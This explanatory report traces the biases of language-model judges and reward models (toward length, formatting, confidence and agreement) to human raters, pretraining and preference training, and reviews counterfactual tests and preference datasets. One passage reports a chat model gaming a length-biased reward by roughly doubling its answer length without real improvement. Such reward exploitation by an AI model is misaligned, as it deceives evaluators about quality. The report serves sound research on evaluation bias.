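# Where the biases of language-model judges come from: human raters, pretraining text and preference training

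## What a judge model is and how a bias could enter it

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually those of other language models. Developers use judges because collecting human verdicts is slow and expensive. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes the typical task as predicting which of two answers a human evaluator would prefer. Developers use the verdicts to rank models on leaderboards and to train new ones, where a judge's scores help determine what the model learns. A judge that gives extra credit for something other than quality can therefore distort both the rankings and the behavior of models trained on its scores.

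Researchers have documented many biases in judge models, including a preference for answers that are long, neatly formatted, confidently worded, in agreement with the user, or in a particular position in the answer order. The origins of these biases are much less clear, but possible sources are the people who label training data, the text a model first learns from, and the later training that teaches it to tell better answers from worse ones. Distinguishing between these sources requires some knowledge of how a judge works and how developers make one.

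### Two kinds of judge

A prompted judge is an ordinary chat model that receives written instructions on how to grade. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. The model receives a user's question and two answers, with instructions to act as an impartial judge and give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. The prompt includes criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and a rule that neither the order nor the length of the answers may influence the verdict. The rule about length can conflict with the instruction to reward detail, because more detailed answers tend to be longer.

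*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes other formats, in which the judge gives a score from 1 to 10, answers yes or no, or chooses from a list. In every format the model generates its verdict as text from its input, so anything that makes one verdict a more likely continuation than another can affect the result.

The second kind of judge, a reward model, takes a question and an answer and outputs only a number for the answer's quality. To build a reward model, a developer usually starts with a chat model that can already follow instructions and adds a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a number. The developer then trains the whole model on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A standard reward model is given no written criteria, so its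 standards come from these pairs and from whatever the underlying model had already learned.

### The stages that produce a judge

Both kinds of judge begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document this process unusually fully in *Olmo 3*, because their institute released the data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering.

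A model at this point mostly just continues text. Lambert gives the example of a large Llama model that had only been pretrained. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on example requests and responses, so that it answers questions in the expected form.

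Preference training comes next. Developers may train a separate reward model on preference pairs and use its scores to adjust the chat model, or adjust the chat model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. A chat model that later serves as a prompted judge has normally been trained in one of these two ways. Many training recipes also include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

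The training stages differ enormously in size, and pretraining uses the most data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe for the later stages, used 2.1 million instruction examples and 150,000 preference pairs, according to its appendix. Volume alone would suggest that a judge's habits come from pretraining. But preference training is where a model learns from comparisons between answers, and a judge's job is to compare answers.

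Released intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, let researchers look for the training stage at which a behavior appears. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists such checkpoints for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, another open model family. Two things complicate the comparison. First, the stages do not always come in the same order. One Apertus model went through reinforcement learning before direct preference optimization. Second, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into the last part of base-model training, so a "pretrained only" model may already have seen a lot of text that looks like a chatbot answering questions.

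### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that A wins about 77% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

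Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the response that the label favors. If the label in this example favors A, the penalty is about 0.26. If it favors B, the penalty is about 1.46, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. After training on many pairs, the model's scores predict the labels.

A label records which answer won but not why. If the chosen answers in a dataset contain more bullet points than the rejected ones, a judge model can reduce its training penalty by giving bullet points higher scores, whether the rater who labeled the pairs liked the bullets or the careful content that came with them. The judge can therefore become biased even when every label is sensible. Bias can also enter without a human rater, since many developers now have prompted judges label the pairs, as Lambert notes.

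### Familiar text: log probability and perplexity

Bias could also enter through pretraining. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which gives the text's log probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability per token. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time.

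Text has low perplexity when it is familiar and the model predicts it easily. Such text may not be true or useful, and clichés also have low perplexity. But a judge model is first trained to predict text, so it is at least plausible that some of its verdicts still depend on how easily it predicts the text it is judging.

### What counts as a bias

In this report, a judge bias is a change in a judge's verdict caused by a feature that doesn't affect the answer's quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) formalize this definition in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. An ideal verdict depends only on how well each answer does the task, while a biased one also depends on irrelevant attributes of the answers or on cues in the surrounding context.

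They distinguish this from plain error. A judge that prefers an answer giving 7 as the square root of 36 may simply have missed the mistake. That is a lack of competence, and its causes may be unrelated to any preference for a style.

This definition is harder to test than it looks because it is causal. If a reward model scores answers of over 300 words an average of 1.5 points higher than shorter ones, it may be biased toward length, or the longer answers may deserve their scores because they cover more of the question. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats features such as length as partly informative about quality. It cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which removing the link between length and reward lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer answer.

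In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) designed a test in which comparing the average scores of texts with and without a feature would mislead. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. Reward models give lower scores to text with typos, and there is no reason for an opening vowel to affect the score. Yet in the averages, an opening vowel seemed to lower the reward, and this apparent effect grew with the number of typos. The researchers instead wanted to measure the average treatment effect, which is the expected change in score when one feature changes and everything else in the answer stays the same.

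They then applied the same correction to several leading reward models and found much smaller length effects than in the raw averages. They concluded that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive measurement. That conclusion is too general. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared short and long correct solutions to school mathematics problems and found significant length effects in all five reward models they tested, though several of the models scored long answers lower. Still, a correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias, and even weaker evidence of where a bias came from.

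### Counterfactual pairs and the skew rate

The usual remedy is to use a counterfactual pair, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. For example, one answer to why leaves turn yellow in autumn might read, "Trees stop making chlorophyll, which reveals yellow pigments that were there all along." The other version might read, "It is worth noting that, as autumn arrives, trees gradually stop making chlorophyll, which in turn reveals yellow pigments that were in fact there all along." The second is longer but adds nothing useful. If a judge scores the first 1.1 and the second 1.4, it favors the padded version.

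The skew rate is the share of such pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins. If padding wins in 140 of 200 pairs, the skew rate is 70%. A judge whose scores don't depend on padding should have a skew rate near 50%. The rate doesn't reflect the size of a win, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3.

Researchers generally have a language model write the variants, but language models tend to change more than they are asked to. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos while rewriting for some other purpose. They therefore rewrote each text twice, first changing the feature and then changing it back, and compared the two rewrites so that incidental corrections would affect both. This works only if those corrections do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) test for many biases more simply, by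 altering an answer or the instructions and checking whether the verdict changes. Zhou and colleagues object that such a check cannot distinguish a biased verdict from one that was wrong to begin with, so they count only pairs that the judge first got right.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected three human judgments on each of 100 counterfactual pairs per feature, and argue that a good judge's skew rate should be close to the human one. This is a reasonable standard for a judge meant to predict human preferences, but a poor test of whether a bias exists, because people may have the bias too. If people pick the padded version 65% of the time, a judge that picks it 70% of the time is close to the human rate but clearly biased by the definition above. The human rate is most useful here as a clue to where a judge's bias came from.

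Matching rates can also hide disagreement. If a judge and a group of people both choose the padded version in 70 of 100 pairs, they might still disagree on as many as 60 of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also report a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which the judge and the human majority disagree.

### Three explanations and their predictions

In the rater explanation, human raters like a feature, their labels reflect that preference, and the judge learns it. In the pretraining explanation, the judge picks up statistical patterns from the text it first learned to predict, and much of this remains after later training. In the preference-training explanation, the learning process itself can create a bias that raters don't have or enlarge one that they have only slightly.

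In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) show how to test such a dispute experimentally. They train each of two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, then check whether the resulting biases vary with the pretrained model or with the dataset. The table applies the same approach to judges. Each column shows what we would expect to see if one explanation accounted for the whole bias.

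| Question | Human raters | Pretraining text | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the bias present before preference training? | No, or only weakly | Yes | No, or much weaker than afterwards |
| Do people show it on the same answers? | Yes, about as strongly | Not necessarily | No, or less strongly than the judge |
| Does it change with the base model? | Little, if the labels stay the same | Yes | Perhaps, if some models learn a shortcut more readily |
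| Does it change with the preference data? | Yes, in line with the raters' tastes | Little | Yes, even when the data differ only slightly |

No single row is enough to identify where a bias comes from. The rater and preference-training explanations both predict that new preference data will change the bias, so telling them apart requires the comparison with humans. That comparison is imperfect because the people who take part in an experiment are seldom the people who labeled the training pairs. A bias that exists before preference training is also hard to attribute, because people wrote most of the pretraining text and it may reflect their tastes.

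More than one of these explanations can apply to the same bias. Pretraining might produce a mild preference for familiar phrasing that preference training then strengthens. Different biases can also have different sources. For example, a judge's bias toward lists could come from human raters, and its bias toward stock phrases from pretraining.

Much of the controlled evidence applies only indirectly to prompted judges. A prompted judge reads instructions and generates its verdict as text, so a result from a reward model may not carry over. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) vary the base model while holding the preference data fixed, which is the right design, but they study reward models and score one-word answers. Fein and colleagues test no prompted judges. Itzhak and colleagues measure general decision biases, such as responding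 differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", and a model can have these biases without misgrading an essay. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial chat models as prompted judges alongside their reward models, but outsiders cannot retrain those chat models from a different base or with different labels.

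## Human raters as the source: length and formatting

The simplest explanation for a judge that favors long, formatted answers is that people favor them too. This explanation holds only if people do have that preference and the training labels pass it on to the judge.

### What voters prefer

Much of the evidence about people comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran the site, extended the formula with four measures of style:

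P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here r is the strength of the model that wrote the answer, and each z is the difference between the two answers in one of four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two values, so that the same gap counts for more between short answers. A gap of 20 tokens becomes 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then standardized these values and estimated a coefficient γ for each feature, which measures how strongly the feature predicts the vote after controlling for the strength of the models and the other three features.

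Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. If two models are equally strong and one's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the formula predicts that the longer answer will get about 56% of the votes. The same lead in list items, with a coefficient of 0.031, adds less than one percentage point. Adjusting for all four features still changed the rankings a lot. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th.

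LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) repeated the regression on the same site with emojis and tone added, and the coefficients barely changed. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a different balance in *RSI Arena*, where ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model and people compared the resulting models in two rounds of blind voting.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
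|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The 2026 estimates rest on only 795 and 1,096 votes, so the swings in the estimates for bold text and headers may be noise. But lists mattered in both rounds, with coefficients seven to ten times as large as in 2024. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, but the 95% interval for the length coefficient included zero (−0.036 to 0.370). Much of the apparent preference for length may have been a preference for the models that wrote long answers, or for the lists in those answers.

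French voters also seem to like formatting. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. A one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only feature in the formula. The figure fell to 19% when they added other formatting, and to 11% when they also added length and several measures of language. In that last version, length was associated with 8.3% higher odds. The effects of features that usually occur together are hard to separate, but some preference for long and formatted answers remains after every adjustment in these studies.

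### From votes to reward models

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues gave an early account of how such preferences could reach a judge. They checked how often a rule that always picks the longer answer would agree with the labels in three preference datasets. It agreed 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, where human raters compared answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% on a set built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and 63.1% on RLCD, a synthetic dataset.

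They then trained a reward model on each dataset and had it score eight answers to the same question. The scores correlated with length at 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. When they used the WebGPT reward model to train a chat model by reinforcement learning, the chat model's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the improvement in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length.

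In another test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. On WebGPT questions, a panel of machine judges preferred the resulting chat model to its starting point 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a chat model trained on the learned reward. The panel may have favored length, but that can't fully explain the result, because taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text and won only 48% of the time.

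These experiments show that reward models learn to favor longer answers from preference data. They give less support to the idea that human taste is the cause. The dataset labeled by human raters had the weakest bias toward longer answers, but the reward model trained on it gave scores that correlated most strongly with length. The strongest bias was in RLCD, where no rater chose between the answers. A language model wrote both, with instructions that made one worse.

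Hu, Song and colleagues make the broadest case that length bias comes from human raters, in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024), later retitled *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025). They found that the chosen answers in 14 widely used preference datasets were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had GPT-4 answer questions concisely, normally and in detail, and scored the answers with 10 reward models. All 10 gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest, and the averages across the models were 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for normal ones and 4.09 for detailed ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that raters prefer detail, that reward models learn to associate reward with length, and that chat models trained on those rewards become wordier.

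The first step of that argument is weaker than it looks, because several of the 14 datasets do not record human preferences. Two are versions of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. Another uses GPT-4's answers as the preferred ones, and a fourth compares human experts' answers with ChatGPT's. Some of the datasets are also mixtures of others, so they aren't independent evidence. Longer chosen answers in such data can explain a judge's preference for length, but they are weak evidence that the preference came from people.

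In data labeled by people, the bias towards longer answers can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest length difference in human preference data and finds that length alone cannot distinguish chosen from rejected answers. Not every judge shows this bias, and some recent reward models score longer answers lower.

### Formatting in human and machine verdicts

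Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared people with judges on a wider range of features. They first counted how often each feature appeared in chosen and rejected answers. They used about 50,000 human verdicts from Chatbot Arena and about 170,000 GPT-4 verdicts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers with those of a fixed reference model. Both people and GPT-4 favored longer answers. The answers people chose averaged 192 words and the ones they rejected 160, while for GPT-4 the averages were 325 and 239.

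For each of the other features, they also built 200 counterfactual pairs by removing the feature from answers that had it. They gave these pairs to GPT-4 Turbo and six other judges, most of them reward models. The table shows the results, with ties counted as half a win in the skew rates.

| Feature | Human verdicts: chosen / rejected answers with it | GPT-4 verdicts: chosen / rejected answers with it | GPT-4 Turbo skew rate | Skew rates of six other judges |
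|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 89.5% | 37.5% to 99.3% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 75.8% | 50.0% to 93.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 80.5% | 28.5% to 77.8% |
| Emojis | 0.7% / 0.6% | 2.0% / 1.4% | 86.8% | 15.0% to 97.3% |
| Links | 1.2% / 1.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% | 87.3% | 27.0% to 84.8% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% | 88.8% | 21.0% to 85.0% |

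People and GPT-4 lean the same way on every feature, as we would expect if the bias came from human raters. Zhang and colleagues say GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger, but their counts don't show this for every feature. The gap is clear for bold text, which is 2.5 times as common in the answers GPT-4 chose as in those it rejected, compared with 1.7 times for people. The two ratios are almost identical for lists, and the human ratio is larger for exclamation marks. People and GPT-4 also judged different questions and answers, so even a clear gap may not come from the labelers.

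The skew rates are better evidence of bias in the judges, but Zhang and colleagues did not ask people to judge the 200 pairs, so there is no human skew rate. The human figures of 7.6% and 4.5% measure how common bold text was, not how often it was preferred, so they can't be compared with the 89.5% skew rate for bold text.

FsfairX, one of the judges, is a reward model built on Llama 3 and trained on a mixture of 700,000 preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues also counted the features in that mixture, and the model's biases matched its training data on all six. Bold text, lists, links and an affirmative tone were more common in the chosen answers, and FsfairX favored all four. Emojis and exclamation marks were more common in the rejected answers, and FsfairX penalized both, with skew rates of 15% and 28.5%.

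The match is much worse for Zephyr, a chat model tuned directly on UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues describe its biases as consistent with its training data, but by their own figures the two point in the same direction for only two of the six features. Exclamation marks, for example, were slightly less common in the chosen answers, yet Zephyr favored them in 72% of pairs.

They also tested the effect of labels directly. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. Its skew rates were 57.5% for bold text and 51% for lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer was always chosen. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the skew rate rose to 88% for bold text and, in a separate run, to 77.5% for lists. Labels can therefore create a formatting bias where there was barely one before.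 However, the experiment would have worked equally well with labels from people or from a machine, so it supports the second half of the rater explanation but does not test the first half.

### Whether a preference for length is a bias

A rater who picks a longer answer may simply want the information in it. Hu and colleagues try to separate length from information by splitting an answer's quality, as a rater perceives it, into two parts:

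quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the rater finds the answer acceptable. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly the information in the answer that the question doesn't already determine. They assume the formula and test it by varying one part while trying to keep the other fixed.

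GPT-4 wrote the answers for the main tests and also judged them against its own normal answers, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. To vary desirability, it wrote answers of about normal length that were illogical, self-contradictory, biased, toxic or full of unrelated details. All of these won far less than half the time. Hu and colleagues also pasted the normal answer three times in a row, which triples the length but adds no information, and this version also won less than half the time. When they varied information mass, detailed answers beat normal ones, and normal ones beat concise ones.

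Whether GPT-4 rewards extra words therefore depends on their content, and its preference for length has a limit. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers within set word ranges, and those under 200 words won 20.7% of the time against its normal answers. The win rate rose to 71.2% for answers of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0% for 800 to 1,000.

This is good evidence that information explains part of the preference, but it doesn't rule out a bias. A threefold repetition is easy to notice. Mild padding, such as opening a sentence with "It is worth noting that", is much less obvious, and none of these tests isolates it. Conditional entropy also can't distinguish information the user needs from information they don't. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks only whether a tweet is offensive. People preferred a short reply, while GPT-4 chose a long one.

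Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who work in technology or research, all with expertise in language models, to judge the same answers as GPT-4. They gave the concise answers a win rate of 10.8%, lower than GPT-4's 16.0%, and the detailed answers 61.6%, compared with GPT-4's 65.8%. This is some of the best evidence for the rater explanation, because people and a prompted judge rated identical answers and their win rates were within about five points of each other. But this agreement doesn't show that GPT-4 learned the preference from people, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found judges with much stronger biases than people on counterfactual pairs.

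When Hu and colleagues replaced the normal answers with reference answers similar in length to the concise ones, the concise answers' win rate among participants rose from 10.8% to 29.6%. Matching the lengths therefore removed about half of the shortfall from 50%. The rest must come from something other than length, such as the content that GPT-4 dropped when told to be brief.

Data from ordinary use also suggest that length is partly a proxy for quality. Liu (2026) analyzed 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes and found that the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when the competing models were about equally strong. Stronger models tend to write longer answers, so the larger coefficient partly reflects their other strengths. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports a similar drop. In the first turn of a conversation, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated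 with 5.56 more rating points, after controlling for the prompt and the model. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, it was associated with 1.84 more points. Length also mattered more for longer prompts, perhaps because complicated requests need fuller answers.

The preference for longer answers is not always reasonable. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Brevity can be a real fault, but preferring a false answer because it is longer is hard to defend. When Wu and Aji had evaluators rate accuracy and other qualities separately, the language models' evaluations became much better, especially on accuracy, but the crowd workers' did not improve significantly.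 Some of the workers may not have noticed the errors.

Correcting for length has had mixed results, although it should make rankings more accurate if length is purely a bias. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer a machine judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This correction raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters also favor length, so the improvement suggests that the machine judge favored it more than they did. But the same correction gave the concise answers in Hu and colleagues' test a win rate of 35.2%, more than three times their win rate with human raters. In the French data, Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that rankings adjusted for presentation measure capability better, and they recommend publishing adjusted and unadjusted rankings together.

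A judge that favors padding may have copied raters who like length for its own sake. It may also have learned a shortcut from sensible labels, if raters chose longer answers for the information they usually contain. The human evidence supports a mixture of both, with information probably accounting for a large part of raters' preference, so a judge's preference for padding can't simply be attributed to its raters.

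### Raters with different tastes

The rater explanation also assumes a common human taste for judges to copy. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, tested how much tastes differ across seven preference datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results concern questions on which people can reasonably disagree.

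A preference for structured formatting is one of the few results that is mostly consistent across the datasets. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. These estimates control for length, which suggests that people like structure itself and not just the longer answers in which it tends to appear.

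Other preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Reddit users reward jokes and informal language, while raters in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, dislike them. Refusing a request lowers an answer's predicted win rate by 31 points on Chatbot Arena. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points. A reward model trained on one of these datasets would learn to penalize behavior that another rewards. Developers often combine such datasets, and a judge trained on the mix may have preferences that no group of raters holds.

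Some of these differences come from the answers raters are shown, since raters can only express a preference about features that vary. PRISM, another conversation dataset, contains answers from 21 models, which differ in style, tone and willingness to engage. The answers in Community Alignment came from a single model instructed to express diverse values, and they differ more in topic and less in style. A judge could therefore learn different things from two groups of raters with the same tastes if they compared different sets of answers.

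Raters within a single dataset disagree too, and formatting divides them most. Movva and colleagues used the rater identities in Community Alignment to estimate how strongly each person preferred paragraphs to lists. The average effect was −0.37, which favors lists, but the standard deviation across raters was 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. They estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs, and the preference varies with age, education and gender.

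A standard reward model can't represent this disagreement, because it gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. If 82 of 100 raters choose a list and 18 choose paragraphs, the model fits the labels best by scoring the list higher. It will then pick the list every time, which matches what most of the raters want but is wrong for the other 18.

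## Human raters as the source: confidence and agreement

A rater can see at a glance that an answer is long or full of lists, but it is much harder to see that an answer is false, and the wording can make it harder still. Raters may therefore prefer answers that sound confident or agree with the user, either because they like these features or because the features keep them from noticing errors. In both cases the labels favor answers with these features, and a judge can learn that preference from the labels.

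### Errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether assertive wording hides errors. They had five chat models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic. Another was to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. Crowdworkers who couldn't see the instructions marked factual errors, and the three researchers also checked a sample of the answers. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

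| Hidden instruction | Error rate according to crowdworkers | Error rate according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers missed many errors in every condition, despite instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they missed far more in assertive answers. They flagged errors at over half the researchers' rate in cautious answers and at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. Their error rates also put the three conditions in the opposite order from the researchers' rates. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per condition, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The 22-point gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

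Other groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality and their assertiveness from 1 to 5. The two ratings correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causal direction is unclear. Raters may reward assertiveness, or good answers may come across as more assertive. The assertiveness question was how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a clear, correct explanation is persuasive.

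A rater's general impression of an answer can also affect ratings of specific qualities. In another test, crowdworkers rated answers that belonged to a different prompt as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge accuracy regardless of the request. An impression of quality could affect ratings of assertiveness in the same way.

The hidden instructions also changed the content of the answers as well as the wording. One model, told to be cautious, wrote that it didn't know much about making sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. That answer deserves a low rating however confident it sounds. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. In a proper counterfactual pair, both answers would have given the same recipe and differed only in tone.

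The missed errors are better evidence that assertiveness misleads raters, since the researchers found no sign that assertive answers were more accurate. But the missed errors may not affect preference labels much. Hosking and colleagues estimated that factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals did. If raters give little weight to the errors they notice, missing an error won't raise their rating much.

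### Hedging at each stage of training

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the origin of confident language by comparing models at different stages of training. They prompted models to answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty, then counted hedges such as "I'm not sure" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain". The pretrained-only versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 and an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 hedged more often than they asserted certainty. Versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a chat model learns from a reward model's scores, asserted certainty more often than they hedged.

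This suggests that preference training made the models more assertive. The evidence is weaker for Llama 2, because the comparison is between the pretrained model and one that had gone through both instruction tuning and RLHF. The findings also concern how models write, and a model that seldom hedges may not penalize hedging when it grades.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues therefore tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by an opening such as "I think it's". They also counted hedges and emphatic phrases in four datasets used to train the model. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw similar openings from an imaginary AI assistant and chose whether to rely on its answer or look the answer up.

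| Wording | Mean reward score | Share of rejected texts | Share of chosen texts | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | not counted | not counted | nearly 90% |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | 2.95% | 2.72% | nearly 90% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 5.02% | 4.47% | about 10% |

Judging by their labels, raters disliked hedging but did not prefer emphatic certainty to plain statements. Hedged and emphatic phrases were both slightly more common in rejected texts. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compared texts directly, hedged ones won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Emphatic texts lost to plain ones slightly more often than they won.

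The gap in the labels is much smaller than the reward model's penalty. A 9% difference means that plain texts won at most about 55 of 100 comparisons with hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the mean scores of 4.03 and −1.86 imply that the plain version should win 99.7% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reward model scored openings with no answer after them, while the labels compare whole texts that differ in many ways. Even so, it is hard to see how such a weak pattern in the labels could produce such a large penalty unless something in the base model or the training enlarged it.

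The weak pattern may not reflect human taste either. One of the four datasets is synthetic. The chat models that wrote the texts may also have hedged more when they didn't know the answer, so some hedged texts probably lost because they were worse. And the reward model scored plain statements more than three points higher than emphatic ones, though people relied on both about equally.

People can also have good reasons to avoid a hedged answer. In a version of the trivia game where the assistant hedged only when it was wrong, participants learned to look up the hedged answers and made the right decision 97% of the time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that when the AI hedged exactly the statements that were wrong, people's acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. When the AI instead hedged based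 on its own estimates of uncertainty, it also hedged some correct statements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%, although the overall differences for this kind of hedging were not statistically significant.

These participants were using an AI, not labeling preference pairs. But if raters react the same way, their labels would train a judge to penalize hedging, even though the raters would often be right to prefer the unhedged answer. Fein and colleagues found that reward models still penalized hedging in 2026.

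### Confidence scores attached to answers

Words of doubt usually change an answer's tone and length as well as its stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided most of this problem by stating confidence as a number. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. An instruction before the question explained the scale. They drew high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

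Reward models consistently preferred the copy of an answer with the higher confidence score, whether the benchmark listed that answer as chosen or rejected. When Leng and colleagues compared two different answers, giving the chosen one a low score and the rejected one a high score, the rejected answer won much more often than before.

These are unusually clean counterfactual pairs, but the stated confidence can still affect how good an answer is. High confidence is appropriate for a correct answer and misleading for a wrong one, so a careful judge would prefer low confidence on wrong answers. A rejected answer isn't necessarily wrong, however, so preferring high confidence on rejected answers doesn't always show a bias. One of the paper's examples is a sensible guide to cleaning and waxing a car that ends with a confidence of 2, and a judge could reasonably prefer a higher number. The bias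 is clearest for answers that contain definite errors.

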